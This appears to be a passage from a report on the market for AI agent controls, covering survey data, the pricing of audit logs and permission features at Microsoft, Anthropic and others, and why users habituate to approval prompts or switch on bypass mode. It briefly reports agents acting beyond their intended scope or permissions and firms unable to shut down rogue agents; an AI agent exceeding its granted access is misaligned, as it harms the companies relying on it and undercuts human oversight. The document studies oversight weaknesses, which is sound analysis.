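Someone in IT has to connect the wholesaler's invoice agent to the accounts system, which gives security staff a chance to ask questions. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually doesn't need IT's help. The developer installs it, pays with a card or uses a free plan, and the agent works with the files and logins the developer already has. A browser agent can use whatever accounts are open in the browser. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents rely on the operating system's permission systems, which were not designed for such fine distinctions.

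Self-serve adoption saves employees weeks of waiting for approval. Some organizations in the AWS interviews still used reviews designed for six-month IT programs. Markovic reports that some teams stop asking for permission if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. The vendor also benefits from the quick start, and it can later offer the employer administrator controls for a product its staff already use.

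An employer may not know which agents its employees use or how they are configured. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes one author's scale for how well organizations manage coding agents. At the lowest level, individuals install and configure the agents themselves, and the organization doesn't know which permission modes or connections are in use. If such a company has no audit log, it is because nobody with the authority to ask for one has seen the product, not because anyone decided against it.

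Most of the evidence on how common unapproved AI use is concerns chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, draws on interviews with people from 27 organizations. Only one organization had seen no unapproved use, which it attributed to blocking such tools early and thoroughly. Elsewhere, unapproved use began before the approved tools arrived and continued afterwards, so buying an official product does not end it. Several participants stressed that this use was casual chat and did not involve autonomous agents.

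Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 54% of organizations have between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to show whether their use is isolated or widespread within a company. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites another survey, in which only 14.4% of technical teams said their agents go live with full security and IT approval. This suggests that many agents built or set up inside companies also miss part of the review.

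A problem with blocking the tools is that employees want them. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an unapproved AI app despite fully understanding the security risk, and who says that "blocking access doesn't work".

### The surveys and their sponsors

Several companies surveyed buyers in 2026, and most of these companies sell products or services that a worried buyer might want. The table shows one result from each company's survey alongside a result from the UK government's survey.

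| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, January | Okta, which sells access software | 150 IT and security decision-makers | Whether security concerns slow the adoption of agents | 69% say they do |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Zenity, which sells agent security | Organizations using agents; number not in the summary | Whether agents exceed their intended permissions | 53% say occasionally or sometimes |
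| IDC, July | IDC, which sells research and advice | Enterprises; number not stated | Share of planned AI spending that goes to security and governance | 16.7% on average |
| Millares, August | Caylent, a cloud consultancy | 200 senior leaders at US and Canadian organizations with at least 1,000 employees | Whether agents may change live systems on their own, given safeguards | 98% would allow it |
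| Zorz, October | Illumio, which sells network security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Whether they can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% can |
| DSIT and the Home Office, April | UK government | UK businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it | Whether they have security practices for the risks of AI | 24% have |

A sponsor that sells controls benefits if a survey finds that buyers care about controls or don't yet have them. It can influence both findings through the questions. The access-control company Aembit paid for another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which had 228 responses, and helped write the questionnaire. The answers may still be accurate, but a buyer who has just read a page of questions about agents' access is likely to rate access as important.

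Small changes in wording can also change survey results substantially. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. Definitions of an incident vary even more. In the Zenity-sponsored survey, 47% of organizations had had a security incident involving an agent. AAP reports a figure of 98% for "a disruptive agent-related incident", from an Economist Enterprise survey supported by Rubrik, another security company. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the accident rate of AI agents.

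*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 27% of respondents to Illumio's survey said the most advanced AI had made network segmentation more important. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder or a faulty agent can't move freely through it. Because Illumio sells segmentation, this result deserves more trust than one that favored its product.

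The UK government's survey isn't tied to a vendor's product, and its findings are less dramatic than those of the commercial surveys. Only 21% of businesses had adopted any AI tools when Ipsos carried out the survey in late 2025. Among those using, adopting or considering AI, 38% planned to introduce security practices for it within a year and 31% had no plans to. However, more than half of the businesses surveyed were micro businesses, while most of the commercial surveys cover large companies. The question also covered all kinds of AI, so the results don't show how many firms control their agents.

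### What buyers require and what they run

Surveys suggest that large companies want more control over their agents than they have. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. In Illumio's October survey, 70% of organizations said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, while 49% could audit every action.

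A company that stopped checking just one kind of routine email could truthfully say yes, so the 70% does not mean that these companies have removed human approval altogether. Still, the two figures come from the same respondents, so at least 21% of the organizations, and at most 51%, have handed over some decisions without being able to audit everything their agents do. 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which is the reverse of the order in a purchasing review.

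Permission controls show a similar gap. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence, a company that sells protection for agents. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access that would do the job. The rest gave agents broad standing permissions, which they reviewed occasionally, rarely or never. At least 61% were therefore confident without limiting agents to the least access needed. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 35% of security leaders could not shut down a deployed agent that went rogue.

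Financial firms, which face some of the strictest rules, also seem to have given AI more autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. By June 2026, according to a Cloud Security Alliance report cited by CIO Dive, 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The Bank counted uses of AI and the Alliance counted firms, so the figures don't measure how fast autonomy increased.

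### Explanations for the gap

Deadlines are the explanation buyers give most readily. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the report attributes to competitive pressure. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (2026) reports a finding by Delinea, which sells identity security, that 90% of organizations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI. The pressure comes from people who gain from an early launch, while the security team gets blamed for an accident. Many surveys question IT and security staff, whose stated requirements may not be the ones the company follows.

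Companies that want faster approval for AI projects may also want more control over them. In the survey that Pogorelec reports, of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, 87% wanted faster authorization for AI projects. Of that group, 91% also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. Both answers make sense if existing reviews are slow and miss problems. If so, a quicker review might bring some self-serve users back.

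Staff time seems to matter more than money, at least for large companies. They plan to put about a sixth of their AI spending into security and governance, according to IDC, but someone still has to work out what each agent should be allowed to do. In Okta's survey, 57% described the effort of securing their various agents, applications and workflows as high. Nandakumara says that the right permissions are hard to define for a new agent and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful, so companies put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". The tools are part of the difficulty. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that existing systems for authorizing people do not fully account for the speed and scale at which agents work.

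Low perceived risk may explain companies' choice of controls as much as deadlines do. Among UK businesses that had suffered a cyber breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Those figures cover attacks in general, most of which were fraudulent emails, but a manager with that experience could reasonably doubt that an agent will cause a $500,000 loss.

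A company that has only had near misses may also conclude that its current controls are good enough. In the Cequence survey, as TechInformed reports, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. For 36% this was a near miss, caught before it did material harm, and 29% reported a measurable impact. The 94% who are confident about their agents' access have even less reason to buy a permission control, since they believe they already have what it provides.

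Part of the gap may shrink as companies catch up. The UK figures offer some support for this. Some large businesses now ask suppliers for certificates, and the share of medium-sized businesses that weigh security heavily when buying software rose from 43% to 54% in a year. However, these changes in how companies buy affect only the agents that go through a purchasing review.

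## Which features are free and which are charged for

Companies that review agents before buying them will usually pay more than other customers, and vendors set their prices accordingly. If a bank's security team refuses any agent without an audit log, the bank will pay for a more expensive plan that has one, whereas a freelance developer using the same agent might never open the log.

### Two versions of one product

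Versioning means selling several versions of a product at different prices, so that customers sort themselves by willingness to pay. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian popularized the term in the late 1990s. A vendor would like to charge each customer the most they would pay, but it doesn't know that amount, and customers have no reason to reveal it. Instead, it can sell a cheap version that lacks something customers with large budgets need.

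Suppose a vendor has 10,000 potential users in small firms and 10,000 in large companies. Their employers would all pay $20 per user per month for the agent alone. For an agent with an audit log and central permission settings, small firms would pay $22 and large companies $35.

| What the vendor sells | Who buys | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One version with the controls, at $22 | Everyone | $440,000 |
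| One version with the controls, at $35 | Large companies only | $350,000 |
| A $20 version without the controls and a $34 version with them | Small firms take the first, large companies the second | $540,000 |

The vendor earns the most by selling two versions, one with the controls and one without. Small firms go without the controls, even though they would pay $2 a month for them and the vendor might be able to supply them for less. If the vendor sold a version with the controls for $22 a month, large companies would buy it too, so the vendor would gain $20,000 a month from the small firms but lose $120,000 from the large ones.

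Audit logs and central permission settings suit this kind of pricing because the need for them grows with the number of employees. The owner of a five-person firm can ask who told the agent to email the customers and check the settings on five laptops, but a company with 2,000 employees can't. Its own security questionnaire also makes it hard to settle for the cheaper version. A small customer won't think an agent without a log is broken. Approval prompts are less suitable because if a vendor removed them from its cheap plan, customers would soon complain publicly about deleted files.

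A smaller headcount doesn't reduce the risk in the same way. A ten-person firm can lose its whole database to a single agent with a powerful key, and it has less money to recover with. Without a log, it may struggle to find out what happened and may lose a large client that asks for one in its questionnaire.

Vendors could avoid the problem by basing prices on customer size. Microsoft, for example, sells a version of Copilot, its AI assistant, for businesses with up to 300 seats (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). A company with 2,000 employees can't move all of them to that plan. A vendor could therefore include an audit log in its small-business plan and still charge its largest customers more.

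### What Microsoft gives away and what it sells

Agent 365, which went on general sale on 1 May 2026, is Microsoft's product for tracking and controlling a company's agents, including some from other vendors. SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers, stresses that Agent 365 does not build or run agents, so customers pay for it purely as a means of control. This makes it an unusually direct test of whether companies will pay for safety features.

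According to its licensing FAQ, Microsoft includes some of the features with any Microsoft cloud subscription, while the others need an Agent 365 licence, which costs $15 per user per month. The table groups the main features by purpose.

| Purpose | Free with a cloud subscription | With the $15 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | A registry of agents; discovery of AI on employees' computers | A map of agents; syncing the registry with other platforms |
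| Identifying them | An identity for each agent | Rules for when an identity may connect, and for managing it over time |
| Controlling them | Approving, blocking or deleting an agent; choosing who may use it | Limits on an agent's tools; protection against data leaks; a controlled environment to run in; detecting and blocking threats |
| Keeping records | Basic usage figures; audit logs and legal searches | Advanced usage figures; audit logs and legal searches |

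An administrator with only the free features can see an agent and remove it, but needs the licence to let it keep working with fewer tools. Many of the paid features are preventive, whereas the simple account of versioning implies that prevention would be free and records would be charged for. The free tier would help the wholesaler in the earlier example deal with an invoice agent that nobody had approved. The paid tier is more useful to a company that wants to give an approved agent wider access safely.

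Microsoft's FAQ lists audit logs and legal searches as both free and paid features, in the same words and without explanation. The paid version may keep more detail or keep it longer, or one of the entries may be a mistake. A shorter summary of the free features in the same document leaves out audit logs. A company that needs the log for a regulator should get written confirmation of what the free tier includes before relying on it.

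### The bill for 1,000 users

At the list price of $15 per user per month, the Agent 365 licence costs $180,000 a year for 1,000 users. If the paid features' only benefit were to halve the losses from agents' mistakes, they would be worth buying only for a company that expected to lose at least $360,000 a year without them. The price looks more reasonable if the controls let a company give its agents wider access, because saving each user three hours a year, at $60 an hour, would cover the $180 annual licence.

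Microsoft charges per licensed employee, each of whom can look after any number of agents, subject to ordinary limits on use. A software firm with 20 licensed engineers and 5,000 agents would pay $3,600 a year, while an insurer whose 1,000 clerks each use one simple agent would pay $180,000, if those agents used the paid features. The software firm may well have more to lose. The price follows headcount, and therefore roughly the customer's budget, much more closely than it follows risk.

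Companies may also struggle to work out how many licences they need. Everyone who uses, manages or sponsors an agent with paid features must have a licence, and a company can break its contract if unlicensed employees benefit. Microsoft recommends licensing all users of agents, but admits that customers have "limited visibility" into which employees interact with which agents.

The $180,000 is only part of the cost for many companies, because Microsoft sells Agent 365 to enterprises only on top of another licence. The usual one is Microsoft 365 E5, which bundles Microsoft's office software with its advanced security products and costs $60 per user per month. For 1,000 users, E5 costs $720,000 a year and brings the total to $900,000. A company on a cheaper Microsoft plan would pay the difference between that plan and E5. It can also qualify for Agent 365 by buying two Microsoft security packages,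 Defender Suite and Purview Suite.

Microsoft's reason for the requirement is that Agent 365 relies on the security products in E5, and some of its features don't work without them. For example, without E5, Microsoft's device-management software can't block OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on employees' computers. The requirement also excludes some employees who already have an AI assistant that can use agents. In an example from the FAQ, a company has 5,000 employees with Copilot and the cheaper E3 plan, and none of them can have an Agent 365 licence. Small businesses can buy the licence on top of Microsoft 365 Business Premium. Small-business versions of the two security packages are not formal prerequisites, but Microsoft says these customers need them to unlock Agent 365's functions.

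Larger customers can instead buy Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that costs $99 per user per month and contains E5, Copilot, Agent 365 and Entra Suite (a set of tools for managing logins and network access). SAMexpert puts the separate prices at $60, $30, $15 and $12, or $117 in total. The table gives the annual list prices for 1,000 users.

| Purchase | Per user per month | 1,000 users for a year |
|---|---|---|
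| Agent 365 for a company that already has E5 | $15 | $180,000 |
| E5 and Agent 365 | $75 | $900,000 |
| E5 and Copilot, without Agent 365 | $90 | $1,080,000 |
| E7 | $99 | $1,188,000 |
| The four parts of E7 bought separately | $117 | $1,404,000 |

A company that already pays for E5 and Copilot can move to E7 for another $108,000, which adds Agent 365 and Entra Suite for less than Agent 365 costs alone. A company that has E5 and Agent 365 but doesn't want Copilot would pay another $288,000 to move to E7, so the bundle is a poor way for it to buy safety features.

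None of these prices covers running the agents. Microsoft also rents out cloud computers for agents to work on at $0.40 an hour, so one used for 2,000 hours a year would cost $800. Each hour a machine runs costs Microsoft money, so it has good reason to charge by the hour. But a permission setting costs it almost nothing for each extra user, so it is much freer to decide who pays.

### How other vendors divide the features

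Anthropic's division is closer to the simple account of versioning. Its Team plan is for smaller organizations, and its Enterprise plan adds audit logs, longer or shorter data retention, and automatic creation and removal of employees' accounts. Enterprise also includes the Compliance API, which lets a company's security software collect activity records and conversation content. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, a company must buy at least 20 seats, or 50 if it buys through the sales team.

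The seat price does not show the full cost of getting audit logs. *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026) lists Anthropic's May prices as $20 per month for either a standard Team seat or an Enterprise seat. But the Enterprise fee covers only access, and Anthropic charges separately for all usage. A 20-person firm that moves from Team to Enterprise to get an audit log pays the same seat fee but loses the usage included with Team seats. Whether that is expensive depends on how much its employees use Claude.

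The 20-seat Enterprise minimum matters more for a smaller firm. Five Team seats cost $1,200 a year and twenty Enterprise seats cost $4,800, so a five-person firm would spend $3,600 a year on unused seats, before paying for any usage. That is 36% of the $10,000 expected loss in the earlier example (a 2% chance of losing $500,000), and audit logs mostly help after a loss. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, a post on a personal blog, discusses ways to avoid the upgrade, which suggests that some small customers want logs but not at this price.

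Runbear, another software company, reports that the Team plan now covers up to 150 people and includes single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many programs. Software vendors often kept that feature for expensive plans too, and critics called the extra charge the "SSO tax". A company with 1,000 employees can't put them all on one Team plan, so Anthropic doesn't need to withhold logs from Team to keep such a company on Enterprise. If it added logs to Team, it would mainly lose Enterprise sales to firms with 20 to 150 employees that now upgrade to get them.

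Companies can set central permission rules without a Team or Enterprise subscription. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that an administrator can deliver the rules by putting a settings file on each employee's computer, even if the company gets the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Sending the same rules from Anthropic's web console is more convenient but requires a paid Team or Enterprise subscription, and setting different rules there for different groups of employees requires Enterprise. A firm with ten laptops can copy the file by hand if someone there knows what to put in it.

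Some companies sell help with configuring other companies' agents. PromptArmor, for example, has an online tool, the *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, that produces settings files for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The files cover permissions, sandboxes and network access. PromptArmor also offers to design a stricter policy for companies that aren't sure what they need. OpenAI has tied detailed records to its plan for large organizations, ChatGPT Enterprise, whose customers were offered a Compliance API when OpenAI introduced it in July 2024.

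In June 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, announced a switch that lets a company's administrators turn off bypass mode for its employees. *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (GitHub, 2026) calls it the first such control in GitHub's centrally managed settings. It applies to employees with a Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise licence from the company's enterprise account. Individual subscribers don't need an administrator to turn off bypass mode for them, but a company whose developers pay for their own subscriptions can't use the switch.

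| Feature | Product | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval settings: stop employees using bypass mode | Claude Code | A settings file on each computer |
| | GitHub Copilot | Copilot Business or Enterprise |
| Administrator controls: one set of permission rules for everyone | Claude Code | A settings file, or Team or Enterprise to send the rules from the web |
| | OpenAI Codex | A settings file written by an administrator |
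| Administrator controls: different web-delivered rules for each group | Claude Code | Enterprise |
| Administrator controls: limits on agents' tools | Microsoft Agent 365 | The $15 licence and its prerequisites |
| Audit logs | Claude | Enterprise |
| | Microsoft Agent 365 | A cloud subscription, though logs also appear in the paid list |
| Log export: a file to download | Claude | Enterprise |
| Log export: a feed for security software | Claude | Enterprise, or an account on Anthropic's developer platform |
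| | ChatGPT | Enterprise, when OpenAI introduced it in 2024 |

The expensive plan doesn't guarantee a complete record. Claude's downloadable log covers the past 180 days, and Anthropic's *Access audit logs* says it identifies chats and projects only by number, without their titles or content, so an investigator could see that an employee had started a conversation but not what the employee asked for. The Compliance API now records prompts and responses from Claude Code and Cowork, but Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists several exclusions from this trial version, including Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

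A company with capable engineers can build some of this itself. Anthropic recommends that customers who need a log of every request use a gateway, a server that relays all traffic between their developers and the model. Anthropic's own gateway software records each request and which employee made it. Sessions that pass through it can't use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and the company has to run the server, a fixed cost that is a bigger burden for small companies.

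### When Microsoft stopped charging for some logs

Microsoft has charged for logs before and later partly reversed that policy. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organizations that used Microsoft's cloud, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so Microsoft's systems treated them as legitimate users.

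State Department security staff noticed the intrusion on 15 June and reported the unusual activity to Microsoft the next day. They had written an alert that used MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when someone opens messages in a mailbox. The department could see this log only because it had bought a premium government licence. Customers with the standard licence had no access to it, so they could not have set up the same alert.

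Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, and officials and members of Congress criticized it for charging extra for the logs that had revealed the attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had been urging Microsoft to include more logs in its ordinary licences. On 19 July Microsoft announced that standard customers would get more than 30 additional types of log data at no extra cost, and that it would keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. US agencies received the additional logs in February 2024. Two months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that had investigated the attack, recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logging at no extra charge.

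The warning from the State Department's log led Microsoft to the other victims, who had paid nothing toward the log. The log was therefore worth more in total than the department had reason to pay for it. Too few customers will buy such a log, as with other features that also protect outsiders. If a vendor includes the log in every plan, more customers might spot an attack on the vendor's own systems.

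Microsoft agreed to extend the logs within days of the public criticism, which also suggests that the cost of supplying them was not the main obstacle. But the pressure was unusually strong, because the US government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, the failure was Microsoft's own, and the attackers had read officials' email. A start-up whose agent deletes a customer's files would probably not face similar pressure. The episode may help explain why Microsoft offers audit logs for agents free, but so could competition or the low cost of storing records.

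### What companies have shown they will pay

Agent 365 is listed at $15, half the price of Copilot, so Microsoft evidently expects some customers to pay a good deal to control AI as well as to use it. Sales would be stronger evidence of demand than a list price, because a company that buys a product must value it at least as much as the price it pays. Respondents to surveys such as Okta's say what they would require without having to pay for it.

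Most of the sales figures Microsoft has given are for E7. By late July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), hundreds of enterprises had bought millions of seats, and the accounting firm EY had deployed the suite to 400,000 employees. That is an average of at least 2,000 seats per customer, so these early customers were mainly very large organizations. In *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that E7 had thousands of customers by the end of October. The number of paid seats was still given as "millions".

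E7 has grown fast for a product less than six months old, but from a small base. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in total. If "millions" means fewer than ten million, E7 accounts for at most about 2% of them.

It is also hard to tell what the E7 customers were paying for. At list price, a company that would otherwise have bought E5 and Copilot pays $9 more for Entra Suite and Agent 365. Its choice shows that it values the two together at $9 or more, but all of that value could come from Entra Suite, and the company might never use Agent 365.

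Buying E7 at a discount is even weaker evidence that a company values Agent 365. SAMexpert lists published offers, valid until the end of 2026, that take 15% off E7 for customers buying at least 100 seats on an annual contract through a reseller. The discounted price is $84.15, or $5.85 less than E5 and Copilot cost separately at list price. Unless the company could get a similar discount on those two, it would save money by buying the bundle even if it thought Agent 365 was worthless. Before the launch, SAMexpert had predicted that Microsoft would need a price of about $85 to attract customers.

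Kelley (2026), in *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, reports that Microsoft's sales targets for the current financial year reward sales staff who move customers to more expensive products at renewal. Some of the growth in E7 may therefore reflect sales effort more than demand for safety features.

The bundle can also hide demand. A company on the E3 plan might be willing to pay $15 for Agent 365 but not to pay for moving everyone to E5 as well. In the figures, it would look like a company that didn't want the product. Low sales to small businesses would be just as ambiguous, because the price they face includes software they may not need.

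Nadella also reported that customers had over 50 million agents in the Agent 365 registry by October, up from nearly 40 million in July. The registry is free, so this number doesn't measure willingness to pay. It may not measure interest in controls either, since the registry includes Microsoft's own agents as well as those customers add. In July, tens of thousands of companies had agents in the registry, but only hundreds had bought E7. Some of the others may have bought Agent 365 separately, but the comparison suggests most companies began with what was free.

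Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, had audited 7.6 billion agent activities by October, five times as many as a quarter earlier. This is evidence that companies have logging turned on, but not that they paid extra for it or that anyone reads the logs.

The clearest evidence that customers pay for a security product comes from the neighbouring market for code scanning. Revenue from GitHub Advanced Security, which scans software for vulnerabilities and helps fix them, grew by more than 50% in a year, and customers use it partly to check code written by AI. A company can see and count the faults it finds in an agent's code, but the benefit of a permission control is much harder to show to whoever approves the budget, because the accidents it prevents never happen.

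Nadella gave investors the number of agents in the registry, but not the number of Agent 365 licences. The number of licences bought outside the E7 bundle, with the prices customers paid after discounts, would show demand for agent controls much better than the E7 total. Revenue at independent companies that sell only agent controls would also be useful, because their customers can't be buying the product to get an office suite. Renewals may be the best test, because the first companies to sign annual contracts for Agent 365 will have to decide in May 2027 whether to pay again, and by then they should know whether their staff use it.

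## What individual users want, and why they switch protections off

For a company, the main cost of agent controls is money. The people who work with the agent have to give their attention to each approval prompt, and they can often turn the prompts off by changing a setting.

### What it costs to read a prompt

Suppose a developer takes ten seconds to stop, read a permission prompt properly and get back to work. At $60 an hour, that time costs about 17 cents. If one prompt in 10,000 would cause harm that a careful reader would catch, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if the harm would cost the developer more than about $1,670. An employee who would bear a tenth of the loss has reason to read them all only if the total loss would exceed about $16,700.

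Those numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day through permission prompts. At 100 prompts a day, careful reading would take almost 17 minutes.

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied the same reasoning to older security advice in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He calculated that if American internet users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fraud through fake messages and websites), their time would be worth about a hundred times what phishing cost. It was therefore rational to ignore the advice. The argument works for routine prompts, but less well for an agent with access to a production database, because the loss from one bad approval can exceed the value of the time spent on many years of careful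 reading. The developer also cannot read only the dangerous prompts, because finding them means reading the rest.

Experience is a poor guide to how carefully to review permission prompts. If one prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, about 37% of developers will answer their first 5,000 without seeing a dangerous one. At 100 prompts a day, the prompts will have interrupted their work for ten weeks without preventing any harm.

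### How approval becomes a habit

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Part of the problem therefore arises before people make any decision, because they take in less of what is on the screen.

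Approval prompts are likely to have this effect. They look alike, the same key dismisses them, and the approved command usually does what the user wanted. In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on.

In the brain study, warnings held people's attention better when their appearance varied. A vendor could vary its prompts too, but users would spend longer on each one, and those who already found prompts annoying might turn them off. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's security results, but agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

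### What Anthropic's usage figures can show

In Anthropic's 2026 figures, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful users would also have a high approval rate. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands approves 99.99%. Users refuse far more often than that, presumably because some commands are unnecessary or mistaken without being dangerous. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing how many dangerous commands they refuse, and most of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command they saw.

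Anthropic lets Claude Code use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, without asking the user. The 97% therefore mostly covers actions that could do at least some damage.

The approval rate also seems to have risen. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, so the share of refusals has fallen from 7% to 3%. Habit could explain the fall, but so could a model that proposes fewer bad commands, or a change in who uses the product. The spread of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, since routine commands that users have already allowed no longer count as approvals.

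Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that developers don't agree to whatever the agent proposes. A plan explains in plain language what the agent intends to do, before the work starts, when changes are easy. But a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Someone who has just corrected a plan may also feel, with some reason, that they have already approved the commands that carry it out. The harm then comes from commands that depart from the plan, because the developer is no longer looking for them.

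In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users, who type their requests in a text window, had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule can be harmless, for example if it covers only the command that runs a project's tests. But 5% have a rule that allows every shell command, and another 43% have one that allows anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which executes whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers the two kinds essentially equivalent in practice. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. So either nearly everyone who has written a rule has one that lets almost anything through, or about half have, which is still roughly a quarter of active users.

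Some of these people may have allowed more than they meant to. Anthropic offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. For other commands, the user has to approve each one separately or write a rule, and a tired user can easily write one that is too broad. The rule can also apply beyond the project it was written for. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's guide to getting fewer prompts, explains that Claude Code combines the permission lists from a user's personal settings and from each project. If a developer allows all Python commands in their personal settings for a hobby project, those commands are also allowed in their employer's project, even if that project's list is narrower, unless another rule asks about or denies them.

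Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, so someone who once stopped the prompts for a test command counts the same as someone who always works without prompts.

A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, because it describes what people currently do. But it counts sessions, so a developer who opens twenty short ones a day counts twenty times as much as one who opens a single long one, and fewer than a quarter of users may be responsible. The figure also doesn't show where the sessions run. Bypass mode is sensible on a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords, but reckless on a laptop with keys to the company's cloud. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward skipping the checks entirely.

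Anthropic published all these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had reason to choose figures that make prompts look ineffective. The counts are probably accurate, since the company can measure them directly. But they come from software developers, who can usually read a shell command and often have a tool that can undo a bad edit to the code.

### How household agents ask for permission

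An agent that manages someone's email and shopping asks different questions of people with much less technical knowledge. Meta and OpenAI both launched such agents in September 2026, called Muse and Dots respectively. The table compares their controls, using Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, and two news reports, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

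| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Access to accounts | The user chooses the apps, and whether Muse may only read email or also send it | The user chooses the apps; ChatGPT's settings control when it may read an account and when it may act in it |
| Approval | Muse asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email | Custom Rules can require approval for an action or block it |
| Purchases | Muse asks first, then pays through the payment service Link | The user approves purchases made with ChatGPT's Wallet |
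| Passwords | The agent can use them but can't see them | A dot can sign in through a password manager, but only the user can change a password |
| Record of actions | A list of everything Muse has done and plans to do | Activity View, where the user can watch and redirect current work |

In Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, a separate program called Sentinel controls everything the agent sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that the agent proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The user can limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Dots use read-only tools for background research that nobody has asked for.

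Both companies save their prompts mainly for actions that ordinary people understand. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, suggests two meals with their prices, and waits for approval before ordering. Most people can judge whether they want a meal at that price, but the employee who wanted to tidy up old files could not judge a command to destroy servers. People may therefore think more about household prompts, if there aren't too many.

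Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so reflexively. Muse is therefore designed to let previously authorized, low-risk tasks go ahead without a prompt. Techlicious doubts that people will read even the remaining prompts, because they use agents to avoid busywork. Approving actions also doesn't reduce the risk from what the agent is allowed to read. Once a user connects a mailbox, perhaps in a hurry, the agent can search years of emails from doctors and banks without asking again.

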